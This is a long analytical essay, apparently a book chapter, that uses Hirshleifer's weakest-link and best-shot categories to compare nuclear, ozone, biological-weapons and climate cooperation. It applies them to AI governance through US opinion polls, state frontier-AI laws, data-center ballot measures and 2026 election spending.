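In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) sorted shared problems by whose effort decides the result. In a total-effort problem, the result depends on the sum of everyone's contributions. In a best-shot problem, it depends only on the largest contribution, and in a weakest-link problem, only on the smallest.

Suppose ten landowners share a low-lying island. If each maintains the sea wall along their own stretch of coast, whether the island floods depends on the lowest stretch, which makes the wall a weakest-link problem. If they all pay towards pumps, how dry the island stays depends on the total they contribute. If any of them can design a better pump for the rest to copy, only the best design matters.

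Hirshleifer showed that selfish people tend to fall short by less when the weakest link decides the outcome, and by more when the best shot does, even though the sea wall looks like the hardest of these problems. Suppose that raising a stretch of wall by a metre costs its owner 2, and that an extra metre of protection is worth 3 to each owner. Someone whose stretch is a metre lower than everyone else's gains 3 by spending 2, and can't leave the job to a neighbour. With the pumps, suppose a payment of 2 brings each of the ten owners a benefit of 0.5. The island gains 5, but the payer loses 1.5, so selfish owners pay nothing. If a new pump design costs 5 to develop and is worth 3 to each owner, nobody will develop it alone, although it would be worth 30 to the island as a whole. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found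 the predicted pattern when they put people in such situations.

But the encouraging result about sea walls assumes that every owner wants a dry island, can afford the wall and knows how high the water will rise. If one owner is about to move abroad and doesn't build, the other nine can be flooded. Uncertainty about the water level also hurts. In an experiment reported in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) found that not knowing how much was needed was especially harmful in weakest-link problems, because nobody else can make up for one low contribution.

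### Nuclear weapons since 1945

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Every government with the bomb has had to hold back in every crisis, but there are few such governments, and each has good reason to hold back because attacking another nuclear power would probably bring about its own destruction. Fear can't be the whole explanation, though. The United States lost in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons on enemies that had none. Those enemies had powerful backers, so fear may have played a part there too, but leaders also seem to have felt that using the bomb would disgrace them.

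It also helps that few governments have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that there might be as many as 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. Today there are nine. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries gave up the right to build them and accepted inspections. In exchange they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognized nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

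*No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) credits the treaty with a central role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. That seems fair, but the difficulty of making a bomb's ingredients also helped a great deal. No treaty could have kept the number of nuclear-armed states down to nine in the world Bostrom imagines, where bombs are easy to make.

The nuclear powers have been worse at keeping their side of the bargain. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) puts the world's nuclear warheads at about 70,300 in 1986 and a little over 12,000 at the start of 2026. Most of that cut came in the 1990s, when leaders in Washington and Moscow feared each other less. The total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for armed forces to use rose in 2025 for the ninth year running,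 according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers to carry them. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia offered to keep to the limits informally, but the United States let the treaty lapse without responding. President Trump said he wanted a better treaty instead. Six days later Russia said it would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*.

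Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, but this seems to have had little effect on its weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, the State Department thought in January 2025 that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit at times, but was confident that it had committed no large violation. Two hostile governments can evidently keep roughly to an agreement for a while if each expects the other to match whatever it builds.

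Progress since then has been mostly verbal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members ended their 2026 review without agreement, for the third time in a row, after the United States and Iran disagreed over how the text should describe Iran's conduct and the attacks on its nuclear sites. On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

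*The 700 Club* (Jeffrey Lewis, 2026) proposes that the United States, Russia and China start with an easy step, each pledging to deploy no more than 700 missiles and heavy bombers. All three are already within that limit, and satellites can count missiles and bombers. Warheads matter more, but checking a limit on them would require inspections beyond anything China has accepted.

### The close calls of 1962 and 1983

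Four Soviet submarines sailed for Cuba in October 1962, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. American forces were hunting one of them, B-59, without knowing it had a nuclear torpedo. On the night of 27 October it had to surface to charge its batteries. The National Security Archive (2022), which publishes declassified documents, has reconstructed what happened next.

Aircraft flew 20 or 30 metres above the conning tower, shining searchlights and firing cannon past the submarine. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. He called for an emergency dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but he couldn't get below quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the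 order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

Much of this is second-hand. One of the main accounts comes from the commander of a different submarine, and the members of B-59's crew who confirmed the order did not witness the exchange on the tower. When Arkhipov spoke in 1997, he almost completely avoided discussing nuclear weapons.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite early-warning system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm. According to Physics Today, his main reason was that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles. He also doubted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself, so even if he had believed the warning, a war would have required his superiors to believe it too. That November, some Soviet leaders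 feared that a NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, was cover for a real attack. According to the National Security Archive, a Soviet air commander ordered his units to prepare for immediate use of nuclear weapons, and crews loaded bombs onto several planes.

Disaster was averted on the submarine B-59 partly because an officer stayed calm and partly because a stairway happened to be blocked. Optimists argue that someone stayed calm in every such crisis, and that armed forces choose and train people who can, but that doesn't account for the luck. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* lists 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which nuclear weapons were nearly used, and warns that there may be many more that governments have kept secret.

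### What eighty years of survival can prove

The most common argument for optimism is that people have had nuclear weapons for eighty years and have survived. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely they would have been to survive if the risk had been high.

Suppose the risk of nuclear catastrophe was 1% a year. The chance of getting through 80 years would be 0.99^80, or about 45%. If the risk was 0.1% a year, the chance would be about 92%. Survival is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk. Someone who first thought the two figures equally plausible should now think the lower one about 67% likely. They should still see about a 23% chance of catastrophe in the next 80 years, if the yearly risk stays the same. Someone who first favoured the higher figure by four to one should still favour it by nearly two to one.

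Survival is much better evidence against very high risks than against lower ones. At an annual risk of 5%, the chance of lasting 80 years is under 2%, so survival is evidence against the view that nuclear powers have been on the verge of war nearly all the time. But it hardly helps to distinguish an annual risk of 1% from one of 0.1%, even though a civilization would probably destroy itself within a century at the higher rate and probably wouldn't at the lower.

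For a catastrophe that kills everyone, even the two-to-one ratio may be too generous. People can look back only from worlds that survived, so they will always find a record without extinction. In the same way, someone who interviews Russian roulette players the next day will meet only survivors, however many bullets were in the gun. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, and they disagree about how much it weakens the evidence. Some argue that a person is more likely to exist in a safe world, which would restore the two-to-one ratio. The effect is weaker for nuclear war, because many people would probably survive to look back on it.

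Close calls are more informative, since people can observe them without a disaster. The political scientist Andrew Bennett proposes assessing nuclear risk by studying such cases in detail. Chatham House's 13 incidents span 40 years. If each had a 3% chance of ending in nuclear war, the risk was about 1% a year, and if each had a 0.3% chance, it was about 0.1%. Historians can argue about which chance is closer to the truth for B-59 or Able Archer, but nobody can measure it, and counting incidents that are still secret would raise both annual figures.

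The people in charge of nuclear weapons were also prepared to accept a high risk of accidents. According to Chatham House, a US Army office suggested in 1955 that the acceptable risk of an atomic bomb going off by accident inside the United States was 1 in 125, apparently per year. At that rate, the chance of at least one accidental explosion over 80 years is nearly even. There have been none, so either the engineers did much better than the Army required or the country was lucky.

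### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, before researchers had fully settled what was causing the hole, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which every country has since ratified.

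Protecting the ozone layer is a total-effort problem. The OECD points out that ozone-depleting gases do the same damage wherever people release them, so each country would like the others to do the cutting. The designers of the Montreal Protocol dealt with this in several ways. They gave poorer countries extra time, and later money and technical help. They began with partial cuts and set up a procedure for tightening them as the science improved. They also banned trade in the controlled chemicals between members and non-members, which removed the competitive advantage of staying outside, as the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* explains. As more countries joined, outsiders had fewer countries to trade these chemicals with, so staying out became less attractive. Joining was voluntary, but the trade ban penalized countries that stayed out, which partly solved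 the problem the pool players failed to solve when two of them could ignore the vote.

Efforts to protect the ozone layer have had very good results. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the harmful gases above Antarctica have fallen by about a third from their peak in 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. According to the 2022 scientific assessment, the ozone layer was expected to return to its 1980 state by around 2066 over Antarctica and by 2040 over most of the world. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since the early 1990s. The 2026 hole was worse, but NOAA (2026), a US government science agency, attributed this to weather.

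Giving up CFCs was cheap, however. American officials calculated that the benefits to the country would far exceed the costs even if it acted alone, mainly because fewer people would get skin cancer. A small number of chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, opposed strict limits until it could expect to sell substitutes. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed to limit in 2016. Cheating was also easy to detect. When factories in eastern China began using a banned CFC in the 2010s, scientists found the gas in air samples taken thousands of kilometres away, and emissions fell again soon after they reported it.

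In the subtitle of *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, DeSombre (2000) describes the treaty as "Particularly Remarkable, and Remarkably Particular". People cooperated to prevent a shared danger that was partly in the future, which is surprising on Savulescu and Persson's account of human nature, but they did so when it required little sacrifice.

### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 governments signed a convention that banned developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. It was the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons, but it did not provide for inspections.

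The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three official guardians, along with Britain and the United States. Within about two years of signing, it had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that hid a new biological weapons programme. The whole effort eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax spores and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat until Boris Yeltsin admitted the real cause in 1992.

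Of the four cases, this one gives the least reason to hope that signatures will be enough. A government broke the treaty's most important promise on an enormous scale for almost twenty years, and other governments suspected it but had no proof until defectors confirmed it. Many Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too. They were wrong, but without inspections there was no good way to show them.

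Negotiators spent six years on a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors wouldn't catch determined cheats and might expose the secrets of its defence programme and its drug companies. Both objections were reasonable. A laboratory that makes vaccines needs much of the same equipment and knowledge as one that makes weapons, and an inspector may not be able to tell them apart.

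Yet no epidemic has resulted from a deliberate attack on this scale. Generals have had little use for a weapon that works slowly and may infect their own side. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did want mass death, and sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, but the attack failed because the cult was incompetent and used a harmless vaccine strain. The convention probably strengthened the sense that germ warfare is shameful, but it did not change Aum's intentions.

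### Climate change

People had plenty of warning about climate change. President Johnson's science advisers described the danger in 1965. In 1979 a committee of American scientists estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, which is still close to the accepted range. Exxon's own scientists made accurate forecasts around the same time, but the company went on to cast doubt on the science in public.

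Governments promised in 1992 to prevent dangerous warming, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. Climate change is a total-effort problem like ozone depletion, but fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, while the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer were used in products such as aerosol sprays. Cutting back on fossil fuels meant higher bills for billions of people. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chose its own target and faced no penalty for missing it. The United States joined the agreement, left, rejoined and has now left again.

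The failure to limit climate change is only partial. Britain has roughly halved its emissions since 1990. Before the Paris Agreement, forecasts of almost 4°C of warming by 2100 were common, and forecasts based on present policies are now nearer 3°C or a little below. Much of that improvement came from solar panels, whose price fell by about 90% in the 2010s. A few governments, including Germany's and China's, paid for much of the early development, which let everyone else buy cheap panels. People made more progress once part of the problem had changed from a total-effort one, which depends on everyone's contributions, to a best-shot one, which a few countries can solve for the rest.

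| Danger | Whose effort decided the result | Cost of holding back | Could others detect cheating? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The least careful of a few governments | Low, since an attack invited ruin | At once | No use since 1945, several close calls |
| Ozone loss | All producers together | Low once substitutes existed | Yes, from air samples | Near-complete phase-out |
| Biological weapons | The least careful government or group | Fairly low | Rarely | A huge secret programme, few attacks |
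| Climate change | All emitters together | High | Mostly | Emissions still above 1990 |

Hirshleifer's categories explain who has to cooperate, but not whether they will cooperate. Ozone and climate are both total-effort problems, yet they turned out very differently. The cost of restraint explains more of that difference, and how easily cheating can be detected explains much of the difference between nuclear and biological arms control. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that people are capable of restraint and don't reliably show it, even when the stakes are high.

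### Where AI falls

Steering AI involves problems of every type Hirshleifer described. Finding a method that makes powerful AI do what its makers intend is a best-shot problem, as long as whoever finds it shares it. Hirshleifer's theory predicts that selfish companies will spend too little on the search, because competitors could copy the result. But one rich government or company could pay for all of it, as a few governments did with solar panels. Adapting to AI, by retraining workers or repairing vulnerable software, is closer to a total-effort problem.

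Using the safety method is more of a weakest-link problem. If a single uncontrolled system could do irreparable damage, everyone able to build one would have to take care, and even the most careful company couldn't make up for a reckless one.

The main uncertainty is whether a single system could do that. If the strongest AI systems can stop weaker ones, safety depends largely on who is in the lead, and a careful leader can protect everyone, but the leader's care won't be enough if attacking is much easier than defending. The answer may differ by threat. Companies can release a fix for a software flaw within hours, but vaccinating a population against a new pathogen takes months at best.

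The number of actors also matters. Nine nuclear powers have been easier to manage than 25 would have been, so it is encouraging that few companies can build the most capable AI models. But nuclear weapons stayed rare because the materials needed to make them stayed rare. The nearest equivalent for AI is a large supply of advanced chips, and the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability falls as methods improve. Once someone has published a model, others can copy it for almost nothing. A rule that covers five companies may therefore work well for several years and then fail as more developers become able to build or copy such models.

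In Hirshleifer's model, each landowner on an island builds a stretch of sea wall, and the lowest stretch determines how well everyone is protected. His hopeful result, that self-interested landowners will each do their share, requires all of them to believe a flood could come. Nuclear leaders had all seen pictures of Hiroshima, so they knew what they were trying to prevent. AI developers disagree about whether catastrophe is likely, and a company that thinks it will never happen has no selfish reason to take precautions against it.

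### How AI differs

*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, calls the comparison between AI and nuclear attack misleadingly simple. It warns against repeating the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous. The objection is a good one if it means that AI may do harm slowly and in many places, but it is a weaker reason to ignore the nuclear record, because several differences between the two technologies make AI harder to control than the bomb.

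Verification is probably the most serious problem. Inspectors of AI would face something like Lewis's contrast between launchers and warheads. Satellites can spot a very large datacenter by its size and power supply, but they can't show whether the computers inside are running a weather forecast or training a dangerous model. Checking that would require inspecting the chips or the software, and companies and governments would raise the same objections about secrets that defeated the inspection system for biological weapons. Any agreement between the United States and China would run into this problem. It may be easier to solve for AI than for biology, since engineers could build chips that record how people use them, but a treaty can't depend on those chips until they are in place.

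AI may also leave governments less time to respond. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning, and people consider that fast. If Amodei is even roughly right about the pace of AI, governments will have to act much faster than they have on any comparable danger.

A scare can make governments act faster. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and, with Britain, had banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The historian Timothy Garton Ash, in *Would even an AI disaster on the scale of Hiroshima be enough*, fears that even a disaster that large would not make people protect themselves from AI. Earlier cases are more encouraging, at least where the danger was plain and a remedy was available.

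Speed affects individual decisions too. Petrov had minutes to think, and Arkhipov had time to look at the signal lamps. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, lists the use of AI in nuclear command systems as an area of growing uncertainty. An AI system might have assessed both situations better than a frightened captain did, but it might also have accepted the satellites' false warning.

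Private companies made CFCs, and governments still managed to stop production. So it matters less than people often suppose that private companies build most advanced AI, whereas governments built the bomb. Companies can even be easier to regulate than armies, since they have to obey the law of the country they operate in and usually want to keep selling there.

AI's value is a bigger obstacle to controlling it than who owns it. Nuclear weapons cost governments money, so governments could save by having fewer. CFCs were profitable, but the companies that made them could also profit from the replacements. The abilities that make an AI model dangerous are often the ones that make it valuable. A model that is excellent at finding software flaws is useful both to people who repair them and to people who exploit them, and nobody has a substitute that offers the benefit without the risk.

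Customers also have more to lose with AI than they did with CFCs. Many Americans stopped buying CFC spray cans in the mid-1970s, before the government banned most of them in 1978 and years before any treaty. This was a real sacrifice for strangers and future generations, but a small one, because roll-on deodorant works about as well.

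## Are people divided over AI itself, and does public anger lead to good rules?

Many Americans gave up CFC spray cans before any law required it, but they have not given up AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more while liking it less. By the end of 2026, that dislike had begun to affect elections and laws. If the two parties take opposite sides, deadlock is likely, because Congress rarely passes what only one party wants. Even if the parties agree, angry voters may get rules that punish AI companies without making AI safer.

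### What Americans say, and how the wording changes it

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five recent American surveys that all picked their respondents at random. He left out polls of people who sign up online, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, a fifth of Americans under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question, 3% did.

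All five surveys found more people negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap depends on the wording. When Pew asked how the growing use of AI in daily life made people feel, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Gallup also offered a middle answer, and again 9% gave the positive one, while nearly 40% said AI does more harm than good. In Quinnipiac's survey, where people had to choose between good and harm, 34% expected more good and 55% more harm. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but forcing a choice seems to have added more people to the positive side than to the negative one, which suggests that many in the middle are mildly favourable to AI.

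But strong feelings are mostly negative. In the Ipsos survey that Roser included, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

Extreme fears are also common, at least when a pollster raises them. In September 2026, 38% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. The 38% is probably the better guide, because people can be somewhat concerned about something that "could potentially" happen without worrying about it much. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that in a Politico poll that month, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Many people evidently hold the belief loosely or think that losing to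 China would be just as bad, since otherwise a large majority would have accepted slowing down.

### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

Four polls from 2026 differ quite a lot on how far apart the parties are. In late May, YouGov (2026) asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, and in June Pew asked about concern and excitement. In late September, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a survey by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. In that survey, 64% of adults called the pace too fast and 8% called it too slow. The widest gap between the parties comes from a question about how serious AI's risks are, in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

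| Answer | Month | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly | May–June | 71% | 66% | YouGov |
| More concerned than excited | June | 56% | 49% | Roser |
| AI is developing too fast | September | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| The risks are very serious | September | 53% | 29% | YouGov |

The gap is 5 to 7 points in the early polls and more than 20 in the later ones. It may have widened over the summer. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that in September President Trump was attacking "doomers" online and pressing for AI to grow as fast as possible. That gave Republicans a reason to worry less, or at least to say they did. But different pollsters asked different questions, and calling the risks "very serious" is a stronger statement than preferring a slower pace.

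A question that stays the same from year to year is more reliable. When Pew asked one in 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. The parties were level by 2025 (Pew Research Center, 2025), and by June 2026 concern was 7 points higher among Democrats. Over those three years, Democratic concern rose by 10 points and Republican concern fell by 10. The national figure was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, so the total alone doesn't show these shifts.

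Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. The parties switched positions at about the time the White House changed hands, and their opinions of AI companies shifted too. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats had roughly equal opinions of these companies in 2024, but two years later Republicans liked them more and Democrats hardly liked them at all. This looks a good deal like the pandemic, when many voters took their view of the virus from their party's leaders. Party loyalty can't explain every change in opinion, though, because concern about AI rose by about 15 points in both parties between 2021 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared and neither party had much of a position.

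Democrats and Republicans still agree on much of what the government should do about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans held these views, though they disagreed more about the environment and about competing with other countries. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 65% of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

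Neither party has won voters' trust on AI. In a *New York Times*/Siena poll in September, 42% trusted Republicans more with AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, a gap well within the margin of error. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant lead. When AP-NORC let people answer that they trusted neither party, 39% did. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better on AI, according to Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

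In late 2026 Americans were divided over how fast AI should go and whom to believe about it, but much less over whether the government should act. This gives legislators a better starting point than they have on most issues. It may not last, because Rothschild found that both parties' positions were still shifting, and a clear message from party leaders could quickly divide voters along party lines, as it did with vaccines.

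### Opinion in other countries

People in poorer and faster-growing countries tend to like AI more. Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. A Pew survey of 37 countries also found that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries, according to Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*. Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern it named the "Paradox of the Worried West", according to Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*.

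People can be nervous about AI without knowing what rules they want. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) studied which rules people prefer by surveying 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They showed each person pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which was better. The proposals randomly varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could work out how much each one affected people's choices without asking them directly.

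A proposal that put safety first was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one that put innovation first (roughly 56% against 44%). That effect was about four times as large as the effects of the other two features. The preference for safety was clear in every country except China, where it pointed the same way but could have been due to chance. Left-right ideology made no difference to which rules people preferred, and neither ideology nor trust in government predicted how much they supported regulation in general.

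This is the best evidence that AI had not yet become a left-right issue in most places. But Lundgren and Tallberg ran the survey in December 2025, before American opinion was most divided, and a split of 56% to 44% falls short of a consensus. Respondents also give up nothing by choosing safety in a survey. The results on international rules are less encouraging, because support was weakest in the two countries whose cooperation matters most. People in the other five countries preferred international rules to national ones, but Americans had no clear preference and the Chinese preferred national rules.

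### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would burden American companies and help China. Critics pointed out that Congress had no national rules to replace the state laws, so the ban would have left most AI unregulated.

Politicians from both parties opposed the ban. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders against it, as did 40 state attorneys general. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. She negotiated a shorter ban of five years with Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion in the Senate, then changed her mind and proposed removing it altogether. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

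The vote makes senators look more united than they were. A small number of Republicans who cared about children's safety, musicians or states' rights defeated the ban. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, it had no chance of passing, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Still, no senator except Thom Tillis of North Carolina wanted to be on record defending it, which suggests that senators thought the public opposed it.

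The ban's supporters tried again in late 2025, when House leaders failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill. In an executive order on 11 December, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would override the states. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, because only Congress or a court can. The state laws on frontier developers survived at least until November 2026, when, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act*, New York opened registration for the companies its law covers.

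Most voters want more regulation, but the federal government's main effort was to reduce how much states could impose. A strong national law might well be better than fifty state laws. The objection to the 2025 ban was that it offered companies relief from state rules without imposing any requirements on them in return.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety measures from developers of the largest models and let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academics for advice. They recommended starting with transparency, and State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, wrote a milder bill along those lines. Newsom signed it as SB 53 in September 2025.

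SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They may not punish employees who warn about such risks. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

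New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After months of industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign only if legislators brought it closer to California's law. The final version drops the ban on risky releases and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It is stricter than California's in one respect, since companies have 72 hours to report an incident. Hochul signed it little more than a week after Trump's order, and it takes effect in January 2027.

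Illinois followed with SB 315, which was signed in July 2026 and also takes effect in January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Anthropic supported all three laws, as Amodei recounts in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He explains that when nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, detailed rules were likely to miss the important dangers, so it made sense to first make companies disclose what they knew.

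The laws are modest. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that faces these duties, and much less for the largest. California and New York can fine a company that ignores its published safety framework, but neither can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. O'Neill's doubt about transparency also applies, because few citizens can judge a safety framework. Illinois's audits partly address this, since auditors can judge the frameworks for the public if they are competent and don't depend too much on the companies that pay them.

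These laws came from expert advice and bargaining with the industry, not from public anger, and most of that work preceded the backlash of 2026. The anger probably did more to keep the laws in force, by making it unattractive for members of Congress to vote to override them. The laws fit the earlier evidence that divided legislatures can still act. But both times a governor had to choose, in California in 2024 and New York in 2025, the companies' objections led to a weaker law than legislators had voted for.

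### Data centers on the ballot

Voters have had a more direct say over data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. On 3 November 2026, 10 states had a total of 41 local ballot measures on data centers, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that voters sided against data centers almost everywhere. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

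These results don't mean that nearly every American town would vote the same way. People mostly organize ballot measures where opposition is already strong, and a town that wants the tax revenue has no reason to hold a vote. But unlike answers to a pollster, these votes had consequences for the people casting them. They also crossed party lines at a time when very little else did. Rothschild describes both parties as struggling with how unpopular data centers had become before the election.

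The opponents gave mostly local reasons, such as electricity bills, water use and air pollution. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans' concern about AI's effects on the environment had grown over the previous year. For a town worried about its water, refusing a data center is a sensible rule that solves the problem.

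Blocking data centers is an imprecise way to steer AI. A data center that trains the most capable models looks much the same to a planning board as one that stores hospital records. A company that one town turns away can usually build in another town or another country. If enough places refused, the shortage of computing power would slow AI down, which some people would welcome, but companies might cut safety research before other work. None of the measures against data centers requires anyone to test a model before releasing it.

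### Money in the 2026 elections

The AI industry began preparing for the elections more than a year ahead. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that supports candidates who favour light national rules. It had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Meta planned to spend about $65 million, mainly on state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards.

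The first candidate that Leading the Future chose to oppose was Alex Bores, a Democratic New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a software company that supplies the immigration authorities, and said little about AI safety. Although this is a strange complaint for technology investors to make, it is an effective one to put to Democratic voters.

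It suggests that the industry knew its own position was unpopular. If voters had wanted lighter rules, the obvious advertisement would have accused Bores of holding AI back. Such spending can also work without changing any election result, because a state legislator who sees several million dollars spent against someone who wrote an AI law may decide to work on something else.

Much of the early money on each side came from AI companies, including Anthropic, a frontier developer with its own views on which rules it wants, so the contest was not simply the industry against the public. Most voters had no political committee or $20 million to spend, and could influence the dispute only by voting for candidates who had usually been chosen for other reasons.

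### Threats and attacks

A few people have turned to threats or violence. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a threat from a man who had been involved with a protest group. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data center, and left a note that read "No data centers". Later that week, according to prosecutors, a man threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt in either attack.

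Two attacks are too few to show a trend, and research on political violence gives good reason to think that hardly anyone approves of them. Groups campaigning against advanced AI condemned the attack on Altman. The two attacks had different motives. The Indianapolis note was about a local building, while prosecutors said the man at Altman's house carried a document about AI's danger to humanity. Reassuring people about their jobs would not have addressed either motive.

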